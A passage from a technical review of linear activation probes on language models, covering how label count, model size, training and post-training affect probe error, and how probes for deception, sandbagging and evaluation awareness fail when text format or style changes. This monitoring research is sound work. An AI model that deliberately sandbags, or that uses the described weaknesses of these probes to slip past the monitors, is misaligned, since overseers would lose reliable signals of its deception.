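This probably understates the effect of size. The analysis left out curves that never rose, which excluded some of the slowest cases, such as instruction-following on the 1B model, where the probe could not learn the concept at all. The four models also come from four families, so they differ in more than size. On high-stakes situations and harmful replies alone, the choice of language model explained about 6%, as much as the choice of test dataset did.

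The instruction-following probes needed more data mainly because their examples covered several unrelated kinds, such as unjustified refusals and answers that contradict a supplied document. When Checkervarty trained and tested on the same kind, the median half-gain size was about 11 conversations for instruction-following and 7 for both harmful replies and high-stakes situations. With all the kinds mixed, it was 117 for instruction-following, 18 for harmful replies and 8 for high-stakes situations. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, so nearly every label helped with every kind. The corresponding AUROC for instruction-following was 0.80. If training on one of six kinds did not help with the others, only one label in six would help with any given kind.

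Another possible reason the curves for general harm and prompt injection are shallow is that the probe needs more examples to learn some kinds of request than others. If it learns some kinds of harmful request from ten examples and others only from ten thousand, its average error falls gradually over the whole range.

The balance of the labels matters as well as their number. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam from only a few spam emails. On Gemma-2-9B, with 1 to 10 spam emails, adding 1,750 ordinary emails raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 compared with training on equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the extra ordinary ones made no difference on average. In the same experiment on Qwen3 models, probes on larger models generally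 did better with the same number of spam emails, which agrees with the direction of Wu and Wei's law. The trend was clearest with 1 to 10 spam emails, but it was not perfectly regular. Tyagi and Heimersheim used one preselected layer per model, which could account for some of the irregularity.

### More labels or a larger model

A team that wants a lower probe error can label more examples or use a larger model. To compare the two options, Wu and Wei fit both laws on the smaller models, solve for the number of labels each option needs, and multiply that number by the model's parameter count. The product is proportional to the compute needed to run the training examples through the model.

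In one case, they start with up to 10,000 labels on models up to 7B and want an error of 0.13 on truth. The laws predict that the 7B model needs 14,900 labels and the 14B model needs 7,230. Multiplying labels by billions of parameters gives about 113,000 for the 7B model and 107,000 for the 14B model. The measured curves confirm that this product is lower for the 14B model, though the 7B model needed about 16,000 labels just to reach an error of 0.15.

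By this measure, faster learning alone never justifies a larger model. The number of labels needed to cover a given share of the distance falls as 1/√N, but the compute needed to run the model on each labeled example rises as N, so total compute rises as √N. A larger model uses less compute only when its lower floor makes the target much easier to reach.

Wu and Wei tested the method on 45 choices in which one option cost at least twice as much as the other. The laws correctly identified the cheaper option in 33 of them (73%). A simple rule of switching to the larger model once the current curve flattens was right in 58%. Two general scaling formulas borrowed from language-model training were right in 38% and 44%, both below the 50% expected from chance. The test excluded choices with smaller cost differences and those in which one option could not reach the target, so accuracy on everyday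 decisions could differ.

The cost measure also leaves out the price of labelling. If experts have to label each example, the larger model becomes more attractive because it usually needs fewer labels. A team monitoring a model it has already deployed may not be able to choose the model's size.

### One token or every layer

The number of labels also determines which probe to use. On Qwen2.5-32B, the last-token probe has 5,120 weights and CC++ has 327,680. The last-token probe learns faster at first, but CC++ reaches a lower error with enough labels. Wu and Wei used results from models up to 14B to predict that CC++ would overtake the last-token probe on truth at 9,300 labels. The measured crossover was at 9,100.

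With few labels, the last-token probe can beat CC++ by a wide margin, such as 0.28 AUROC at 32 labels on the 72B model. CC++ first moves ahead at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. The laws predicted the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, for 82% of 200 random combinations of model and label count drawn from all six tasks. Always switching to CC++ at 10,000 labels did so for 68%.

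A similar trade-off appears within a single layer. Wu and Wei compared reading the last token with learning a weighted combination of the last 64 tokens. With 100 labels, the last token was better on all three models they tried. The combination was better from 3,162 labels upward on the 1.5B model, 1,000 on the 7B model and 316 on the 32B model.

Adding a hidden layer to the last-token probe brought no gain, so the improvement comes from access to more tokens and layers. Wu and Wei also tried heads that first compress the activation to 4, 16 or 64 numbers. These matched the ordinary probe in 201 of 210 comparisons, but this is weak evidence against larger heads because two linear steps in a row are still a linear function.

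### Scoring the whole curve with a code length

An older approach condenses the learning curve into one number. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, and Bob has only the activations. The score is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover the labels. The message can be short if the labels are easy to predict from the activations.

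In the online version, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probe and a way to train it. Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed, at one bit each when there are two classes. Both then train the same probe on that block. If the probe gives the next label a probability p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits at p = 0.1. After each block, they retrain on all the labels sent so far.

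This invented example uses 800 labels and two models. Each probability is the one the current probe gives to every correct label in the block.

| Block | Labels | Model 1: probability | Model 1: bits | Model 2: probability | Model 2: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.7 | 51 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.8 | 64 | 0.6 | 147 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.9 | 61 | 0.8 | 129 |
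| Total | 800 | | 277 | | 476 |

The code lengths show that the first model's probe learned much faster. Accuracy after training on all 800 labels would not show this difference if it were the same for both models.

Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels. Its length is the number of bits needed to describe the weights, to no more precision than necessary, plus the number needed to describe the labels given those weights. Simpler probes have shorter descriptions, so this code measures how complicated the probe has to be. The two codes gave similar results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes both as standard methods.

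Code length can correct a misleading accuracy score. A probe with two hidden layers, trained on the word vectors at the bottom of ELMo, tagged parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy and scored 96.3% on the control task with random tags. Judged by accuracy, the vectors seemed to encode the random tags better. But the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, because the probe needed far more data to memorise arbitrary tags.

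Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, point out that the online code length is the area under the curve of loss against label count, so a long code can mean either slow learning or a high final loss. The ranking of two models can also depend on how many labels the researcher has. Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing a target loss and counting the labels needed to reach it, much as Wu and Wei do with probe error.

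Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the part of the code that the finished model would still have to pay. They developed the measure for fine-tuning, but the same formula works for a probe:

excess = online code length − number of labels × final test loss in bits

If both final probes in the example assigned each correct label a probability of 0.95, encoding 800 new labels would still take 59 bits with either probe. The excess would be 217 bits for the first model and 417 for the second. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the code would be long but the excess would be close to zero, because the probe would have nothing to learn.

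## What the model was trained on: exposure, length of training and fine-tuning

Training a model further can lower the probe error that remains no matter how many labels the probe gets. The Allen Institute for AI releases checkpoints from the training runs of OLMo-3, its family of open models. After 10,000 training steps, the last-token probe's error on truth for the 7B OLMo-3 model levels off at 0.286 as labels are added. That is higher than the 0.26 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a fully trained model one-fourteenth the size. By the end of pretraining, the 7B model's error has fallen to 0.111.

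Later in training, a model has been trained on individual facts more often and has also become better at processing text in general. Researchers have studied the first effect by counting how often particular facts occurred in training data, and the second by probing for information that appears only in the prompt.

### Counting how often a fact occurred

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 types of fact, such as a country's capital, a person's mother or the instrument a musician plays. They dropped one type from the analysis because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. For the rest, they counted how often the subject and object of each fact, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", appeared together in the training data of the models OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

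The OLMo releases let them reconstruct the exact batches of text used in training, so they could count the pairs each model had been trained on by each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J they had only the full dataset, so they counted pairs in whole documents. A passage can contain both names without stating the fact that relates them, but earlier work had found co-occurrence to be a good approximation.

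Merullo and colleagues didn't train probes. They used linear relational embeddings, a method that Hernandez and colleagues (2024) had applied to language models. It tests whether a single linear map can take the model from subject to object for every example of a relation. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at the subject in a middle layer. Let o be the activation at the last token of the final layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some complicated function, o = F(s). Close to one example's subject sᵢ, a linear approximation of it is

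F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The matrix Jᵢ records how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. The right-hand side is a matrix times s plus a constant, so it has the same form for every example, and the method averages the two parts over eight examples:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

If activations were single numbers, averaging the local lines 3s − 1 and s + 5 from two examples would give 2s + 2. Because the averaged W tends to be too small, the researchers also multiplied it by a constant chosen for each relation.

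Merullo and colleagues scored each map by its causality. They used the map to edit the subject's activation so that the model should give another answer from the same relation, and causality is the share of these edits that work. For example, an edit to "Miles Davis" should make the model predict "guitar". Another score, faithfulness, measures how often the map and the model predict the same token. They relied on it less because an early checkpoint that gives the same answer to everything can score well.

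A good map implies that something like a linear probe exists. The model scores "trumpet" by taking the dot product of o with that word's row u in the output matrix. If o is close to Ws + b, the score is close to

u·(Ws + b) = (Wᵀu)·s + u·b

This is a weighted sum of the entries of s plus a constant, which is the form of a probe for trumpeters. The calculation ignores the rescaling before the output matrix. A probe might still pick out trumpeters even if no single map works for all instruments.

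### Thresholds

Average causality for a relation correlates more strongly with the average number of times the subject and object appear together (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appears. Co-occurrence therefore seems to matter more than the frequency of either one.

Merullo and colleagues counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if its causality was above 0.9. In each model, relations reached this level on average once they had more than a certain number of co-occurrences per pair.

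| Model | Parameters (billions) | Co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | about 4,000 |

Some relations below the threshold also have good maps. The threshold applies to the average over a relation, so an individual fact doesn't necessarily become readable at its thousandth occurrence.

It made little difference when in training the occurrences happened. Relations above the threshold had high causality even at the 41-billion-token checkpoint. This helps separate the effect of a fact's total count from that of its share of the text. If pairs occur at a steady rate, one that reaches 1,000 occurrences within 41 billion tokens is about 49 times as common as one that takes 2 trillion. A single threshold for all checkpoints therefore suggests that the count matters more than the share. Share was decisive in the toy networks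 used to study superposition, but those networks were trained until they stopped improving, whereas a real model's training may not include a rare fact enough times.

The smaller OLMo model needed four times as many co-occurrences as the larger one. This fits the prediction that rare features need larger models, but two models are too few to establish it. GPT-J is nearly as large as OLMo-7B but needed twice as many co-occurrences, so size can't be the only influence. The different counting method doesn't explain the gap, because whole-document counts were only about 6% higher when Merullo and colleagues tried both methods on OLMo's data.

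The main weakness is that these are correlations. Frequent relations, such as those about countries, may also be easier to represent for reasons unrelated to frequency. Training a model on text with altered counts would test the effect of frequency more directly.

A model can also recall facts without a good linear map. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples in the prompt, but causality for this relation was only 44%. Each star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average in the whole training set. Companies and their products also appeared together rarely, and accuracy for that relation was much higher than causality. For some other relations, the linear map developed before accurate recall. At one stage of training, causality for foods and their countries of origin was 65% while accuracy was 42%. By the end of training,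 the two scores differed by 11 percentage points on average.

These exceptions may not carry over to truth probes. The map starts from the subject alone, whereas a truth probe reads an activation after the model has processed the whole statement. The layers in between could have looked up the constellation non-linearly and stored the result of the comparison along a single direction.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers usually can't count exposure directly. Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate it from the quality of a model's linear maps. They fitted a regression to OLMo-7B and used it to estimate how often objects occurred in GPT-J's training data. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's answer probabilities. But the estimates of co-occurrence, the count most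 closely tied to linear structure, were barely better than guessing the average. Individual estimates can also be far off. Princess Diana occurs about 27,000 times in GPT-J's data, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that she is Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she is Prince Harry's.

### Why next-token training could produce linear structure

Frequency helps explain which facts get a linear map, but not why a network with non-linear steps would produce linear maps at all. Merullo and colleagues describe a theory by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that gives two reasons. The first is that frequencies in the training data can meet a condition that requires matching log-odds between subjects and objects. The second is that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, tends to produce linear structure even when the data don't meet that condition.

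The output layer shows why log-odds matter. If a model gives tokens A and B the scores u_A·h and u_B·h, and converts scores into probabilities in the usual way, then

log(p_A / p_B) = (u_A − u_B)·h

The log-odds between any two tokens are therefore a linear function of the final activation. Suppose that replacing "king" with "queen" changes the log-odds of "he" against "she" by the same amount in every sentence. Each replacement must then move the final activation by the same distance along the direction u_he − u_she. A probe could use this direction to read the concept.

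Logistic regression converges on the boundary with the widest gap between classes, and gradient descent could favour linear structure in a similar way. A language model's output layer is a logistic regression over tokens, so training could push different examples of the same distinction towards a common direction.

The equation applies only to the final layer and to distinctions that affect the next token. Truth is harder to explain, because no single word appears only after true statements. The equation also doesn't explain why probes read truth best in the middle of the network or somewhat later.

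A small experiment on Llama-3.2-1B found that the activation at a token partly encodes, in linear form, the score the model gave that token when predicting it one step earlier. This signal could help a truth probe. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* describes fitting a linear map from the activation to the score. The map explained more than 60% of the variance in the second half of the network, apart from the last layer.

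Exposure could make a truth probe work by leaving this trace. A model that has often seen "Bruce Darnell" near "United States Army" should give "Army" a higher probability than "Marine Corps". A probe could then classify the statement by how probable the model found its last words, without reading any general concept of truth. This is speculative, because the experiment used ordinary text and no true or false statements.

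### Longer pretraining

Wu and Wei trained last-token probes on OLMo-3 checkpoints with up to a million labels. The table shows the probes' error on truth with a million labels.

| Checkpoint | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | not tested |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

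Between the first checkpoint and the end of stage 1, the error fell by 47% for the 7B model and 42% for the 32B model. The later stages reduced it by a further 26% and 30%. If all remaining errors came from facts the model hadn't learned, as in the simple calculation for Qwen2.5, the 7B model would have known 24% of the facts at the first checkpoint, 45% at the end of stage 1 and 53% when it was released.

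At the end of stage 1, the 32B model had an error of 0.103, slightly below the finished 7B model's 0.111. In this family, the later stages therefore reduced the 7B model's error by roughly as much as a fourfold increase in size would have. At each of the three points where both models were measured, the 32B model's error was 62–68% of the 7B model's. If this ratio held more widely, a scaling law could treat size and training length as separate factors. Wu and Wei suggest such a law as future work, but two sizes are too few to fit one.

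Developers often change the mixture of text in the later stages of training, so the second drop may not be due to longer training alone. Differences between model generations are even harder to attribute to a single cause. Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters have errors of 0.14 to 0.29, higher than those of any other family that Wu and Wei tested at similar sizes. Developers usually train newer families on more text, but they have also made other changes.

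### Information that exposure cannot supply

Longer training can also make information readable when the model has never seen it before. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested this with random pairings of names and tasks, called bindings. Each prompt lists several names with a task for each, adds some distracting words, then asks for one name's task. Every prompt uses new pairs, so the model couldn't have memorised them in training. A probe reads the activation at the last token and tries to pick the right task from 25 candidates. With six pairs in the prompt, choosing at random from the listed tasks gives an accuracy of 0.167.

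The test used Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on the same text at every size. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, probe accuracy rose during pretraining and ended at 0.65 to 0.71. In the models with 160 and 410 million, it did not reliably increase and stayed close to the baseline.

Most of the change happened between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, with little further gain up to 6.9 billion. This looks unlike the gradual power law that Wu and Wei found for truth. The training text was the same, and the 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model (16 compared with 24), so neither different exposure nor greater depth explains the jump. The 1B model is twice as wide, though, with 2,048 entries per activation.

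Part of the pattern may depend on the choice of layer, because these probes always read the middle one. In a second implementation, with different code and a layer chosen on separate data, accuracy on the 1.4B model rose from 0.261 at the first checkpoint to 0.972 at the last. The similar final scores of the three larger models could therefore reflect a limit of the middle layer. Selecting a layer doesn't seem to help the 410M model, whose accuracy in another test with a selected layer stayed between 0.058 and 0.150 throughout training.

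Ravulapalli and Chadha also report rising accuracy in two OLMo-2 models. Accuracy ended at 2.3 times the baseline in the 1-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times in the 13-billion-parameter model. These figures are weaker evidence than the Pythia results because the release doesn't include the code behind them.

### Training that rearranges activations

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the effective number of dimensions of activations in OLMo and Pythia models fell sharply and then rose during pretraining, before a third phase began. Memorisation of short word sequences peaked during the rise. A probe trained on few labels does better when activations vary mainly along a few useful directions, so its error might not fall steadily across these phases even if the lowest achievable error does.

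In small models, late training can also move activations away from the directions that matter for the output. An earlier version of Xu (2026), *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, reported this under the title *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*. The study used 1,000 passages of web text to measure how well distances between activations matched differences between the model's predictions. It compared the match in the 100 directions most closely tied to the output matrix with the match in random sets of 100 directions.

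In Pythia-410M, the output directions clearly beat random ones in 24 of 25 layers by step 512. By step 96,000, they did much worse than random ones in some late layers. This mismatch grew until training ended at step 143,000, although the model's predictions kept improving. The 70M and 160M models also ended with this mismatch. Pythia models with a width of 2,048 or more kept the match, though one came close to losing it at a single layer.

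Linear probes still worked in the affected layers. In Pythia-410M, a probe for the topic of news articles kept an accuracy of around 0.85. Xu found that a single direction with very high variance had come to dominate the distances, and removing it restored the match with predictions. Difference of means might do worse in these layers because, unlike logistic regression, it can't learn to give such a direction little weight. Xu didn't compare the two methods.

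A news topic is broad and should be easy to read, so rarer concepts might not survive as well. Xu also tested three models from other families, all with widths of 2,048 or more. None showed the mismatch in its intermediate layers, but Gemma-2-2B showed it at the final layer.

The mismatch probably does not explain why the binding probes failed on small Pythia models, because the probes were already failing at early checkpoints, long before the mismatch appeared.

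### Post-training

Wu and Wei fitted their laws to base models, but most deployed models are post-trained. Post-training involves supervised fine-tuning on example answers, sometimes preference tuning (which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers), and then reinforcement learning. In OLMo-3, probes for truth had lower error on the post-trained models than on the base models at every number of labels tested.

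| Model | Probe labels | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14–0.16 |
| 7B | 1 million | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.11 |
| 32B | 1 million | 0.072 | 0.062 |

At a million labels, the supervised, preference-tuned and final versions were within 0.002 of each other, so supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all the gain. Preference tuning helped further only for the 7B model at 1,000 labels, where it lowered the error from 0.16 to 0.14.

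Qwen2.5 has a post-trained version at all seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, probes on the post-trained models had errors 13–40% lower than those on the base models. They also needed far fewer labels to learn. In the label law, the constant B, which is the half-way point for a model with 1 billion parameters, fell from 281 labels to 16, though the second figure is an extrapolation because the smallest label count was 32. Laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error for the post-trained ones in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. A team that used base models to forecast error for post-trained ones would therefore tend to collect more labels than it needs.

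Two newer post-trained models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, didn't show the gain. Their errors were 0.036 and 0.037, while the size law for Qwen3.5 base models gives 0.032 at that size. This is only weak evidence that post-training made them worse, because the largest base model used to fit the law has 9 billion parameters, and models within a family can lie up to 0.018 from their line.

The effect of post-training is more likely to come from the position of the probe than from the model learning obscure facts, because post-training uses far less data than pretraining. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model would reply. A post-trained model has learned to prepare a reply there, and whether the user's claim is true often affects what a good reply would be. Pretraining does less to encourage a model to carry that information to the last token.

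This would explain why the number of labels needed fell so sharply while the error at very large label counts fell only moderately. If it is right, CC++ should gain less from post-training than the last-token probe does, because CC++ reads every token and layer. Wu and Wei did not test this, since they used only the last-token probe on post-trained models.

The binding task shows a similar pattern. On OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning raised probe accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953 and cut the model's own errors on 400 prompts from 194 to 58. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then made little difference to either. The prompts gave the model all the information it needed, so here too the gain can't have come from learning new facts.

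Other kinds of post-training can make information harder to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an OLMo-3 7B model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. When they trained a new binding probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.792. A probe trained once on the base model and left unchanged fell to 0.714. Retraining recovered about half of the loss, so part of the loss occurred because the original probe's weights no longer suited the new activations. These figures come from a single training run, but they are a reason to retest a deployed probe after each model update.

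### Narrow fine-tuning

To test whether a method can detect an unusual behaviour, researchers often fine-tune an ordinary model on a small, uniform dataset until it shows that behaviour, such as treating a false claim as true or giving reckless financial advice. They call these fine-tuned models "model organisms". Such tests may be too easy, because narrow fine-tuning can leave signs of the training data even in the model's activations on unrelated text.

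*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 test models fine-tuned from seven ordinary models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each test model, the researchers ran 10,000 samples of general text through both the fine-tuned model and the original. They then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across samples at each of the first five tokens, which gave a vector δ for each position.

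To interpret δ, they found the words it most promoted and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote replies. One model had come to prefer cats after fine-tuning only on sequences of numbers. Its δ promoted the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With δ added, the model's reply to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

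The researchers suspect that the models overfit to a subject all the fine-tuning examples share. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the fine-tuned models did worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but sometimes the model also learned the intended behaviour less well.

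The experiments compared two models and didn't train probes on labelled text. How far the results apply to probes depends on where the labels come from. If fine-tuning added exactly the same δ to every activation, a probe's score would become

w·(h + δ) + b = w·h + b + w·δ

Every score would change by the same amount, w·δ. When all the examples come from the fine-tuned model, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, so a constant trace wouldn't help a probe separate two kinds of text. But if the positives come from the fine-tuned model and the negatives from the original, the probe can separate them by detecting δ alone. It could then give high scores to text where the behaviour never occurs.

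Fine-tuning could also make the concept easier to read within one model. Training repeatedly on a single subject might strengthen that subject's direction, and a stronger feature needs less width to stand out from interference. A probe could then score higher on a small fine-tuned model than on an ordinary model of the same size, which learned the behaviour from scattered examples. This is an inference from the superposition theory, but it is a reason not to use a narrowly fine-tuned model to estimate how large an ordinary model must be for a probe to read the concept. A model fine-tuned with ordinary text mixed in would be a better guide, provided it still shows the behaviour.

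Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and found that it linearly represents the order in which it was trained on the data, according to the post about next-token accuracy. The post suggests that this could be because the model predicts recent data better. Whatever the cause, if researchers fine-tune a model on true statements in one stage and false ones in another, a probe might separate them by stage rather than by truth. Mixing true and false statements in every stage would prevent this.

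## Text format: when a probe reads layout instead of the concept

If every deceptive example in a dataset is a multiple-choice answer and every honest one is free text, a probe could separate the two classes perfectly by detecting the lettered options, even if the model had no internal signal for deception. Testing on held-out examples from the same dataset doesn't reveal this format confound, because their format also matches their label.

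A high score on held-out data can be misleading when the two classes differ in layout. Suppose one entry of an activation tracks layout and another tracks the concept, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. In the training data, the two classes are 2 apart on average in the layout entry and 0.5 apart in the concept entry. A difference-of-means probe then has weights w = (2, 0.5). Its AUROC is 0.93 on held-out data with the same confound, 0.53 if every test example has the same layout, and 0.10 if the layouts are swapped so that the deceptive examples are now the free text.

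An AUROC of 0.10 means the probe ranks only 10% of pairs in the right order. Flipping the probe's sign would give 0.90, but a researcher needs labelled examples of the new kind to know that the sign is wrong.

### Three kinds of reasoning from three benchmarks

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a case in which task format and reasoning type are completely confounded. They ran Qwen3-14B on 250 problems from each of three benchmarks and trained a probe to identify the type of reasoning.

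| Benchmark | Problems | Assigned type | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | logic questions about a passage | deduction | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | induction | 4 |
| αNLI | choosing the best explanation of two observations | abduction | 2 |

At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate on held-out problems. A probe for the benchmark was necessarily just as accurate, because the two sets of labels are the same. Accuracy stayed near 100% when the team kept only the two benchmarks with four options, so the number of options is not the only clue. The benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and subject matter.

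The team then tried to remove format by residualisation. They fitted a regression that predicts each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left:

residual = h − (h predicted from format)

Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation.

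That conclusion doesn't follow, because accuracy would have fallen to about chance whatever the model represented. Benchmark and reasoning type coincide exactly, so removing what the benchmark predicts also removes what the reasoning type predicts. Suppose one entry of the activation encoded reasoning type perfectly, with values of 9 and 11 for two deduction problems and 1 and 3 for two abduction problems. The regression would predict 10 for the first benchmark and 2 for the second, leaving residuals of −1 and 1 for both, so the classes would be identical. In general, the subtraction gives every class the same mean, though the regression's penalty may leave a trace of the difference, and logistic regression on classes with equal means learns weights of zero.

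Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and suggest removing only option count and response length. But option count identifies every abduction problem, so removing it would still remove the average difference between abduction and the other two types. Only the contrast between deduction and induction would be tested fairly. They also report that a classifier given only the option count was 33.3% accurate. Labelling every two-option problem as abduction and guessing between the other two types would give an accuracy of about 67%, so this baseline probably didn't work as intended.

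Two further experiments looked for reasoning types in the model's behaviour. In the first, the team compared the model's written solutions with a description of each type. The closest description was the assigned one in 42.5% of cases, which is above chance but could again reflect the benchmarks' subject matter. The second used steering, adding a vector to the activations while the model writes. The team tested it on at most 15 problems the model had previously got wrong. Adding the difference between two types' mean activations corrected 40.0% of them, against an average of 31.7% for random directions. The p-value was 0.286, which corresponds to 5 of the 20 random directions doing at least as well. With so few problems, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. A model can also represent a distinction along a direction that it doesn't use to solve problems.

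The study therefore shows that its design can't tell reasoning type from benchmark. Whether Qwen3-14B represents reasoning type remains open.

### Breaking the link between layout and label

A crossed design would include every type of reasoning in every format, preferably from the same source. Format would then no longer predict the label, so researchers could subtract its effect without also subtracting the concept.

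Devbunova did part of this for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe for this concept is usually trained to separate benchmark questions from the opening messages of real chats. Devbunova matched the two sets in length, had another model rewrite chat messages as benchmark-style questions, and trained a second probe on data with both layouts in each class. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as tests.

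| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on both layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned to recognise a layout. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone, without the rigid structure, had almost no effect on it.

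The second probe's success is harder to interpret. All the user messages come from one collection and all the dialogue lines from another, so each context still corresponds to a single source. The opening line of a dialogue gives little evidence of whether someone is testing the model, so a score of 100% on these lines suggests that the probe may have detected the benchmark's style.

### Deception probes on small models

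*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes that separate honest from deceptive responses in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An independent researcher later trained similar probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of the same datasets. The researcher ran the 70B model's responses through each small model, so the text stayed the same while the activations changed. The probes averaged the activations over all tokens in a response.

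On held-out examples from the dataset the probes were trained on, the average AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468. The most striking failures came from probes trained on role-playing dialogues and tested on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

| Model | AUROC, role-playing to sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
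| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

The standard errors are at most 0.016, so chance can't explain these scores. All five probes tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

The role-playing examples are free dialogue and the sandbagging examples are multiple choice, but this difference alone would not reverse the ranking of the sandbagging examples, because it would add about the same amount to every score. A reversal requires a cue that varies within the sandbagging data and is associated with deception in the opposite direction from the role-playing data. The source of the question could be such a cue, since most of the honest answers are to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and most of the deceptive ones are to questions from WMDP, which covers dangerous subjects. Classifying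 answers by source alone gives an AUROC of 0.946. The difference in source might also help explain why probes trained on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging examples, even in the 1B model.

The same researcher then tested whether the reversal depended on which tokens the probe averaged. The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B and 912 sandbagging responses, each in its original form and reduced to one fixed sentence stating the chosen answer. The researcher trained a separate probe on role-playing for each averaging rule.

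| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

On the original responses, averaging only the last four tokens removes the reversal, although the resulting AUROC of 0.577 is not much better than guessing. The fixed sentence raises the AUROC under one rule and lowers it under the other. The reversal therefore depends partly on how the researcher summarised the response, so it doesn't simply reflect how the model encodes deception.

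These results don't prove that layout caused the reversal, because the fixed sentence also removed the model's written reasoning, which was the basis for the deception label. In earlier trials, removing the formatting tags alone made little difference, and the fixed sentence had almost no effect on Gemma-2-9B when the probe averaged the whole response.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training the probes on several styles brought the average AUROC on unseen styles back to about 0.98. Probes on larger models had seemed more fragile, but this training worked at both 4B and 27B, so Kumar attributes the apparent decline in robustness with size to the narrow range of training examples.

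An ordinary probe may miss a transferable signal because it gives most weight to features of its training source. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports this pattern. The paper splits activations into principal components and uses a language model to select those that seemed to reflect deception in general. It then compares an ordinary probe with one limited to the selected components and one limited to the components that actually transferred best. The probe limited to the selected components closed 78% of the gap between the other two on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

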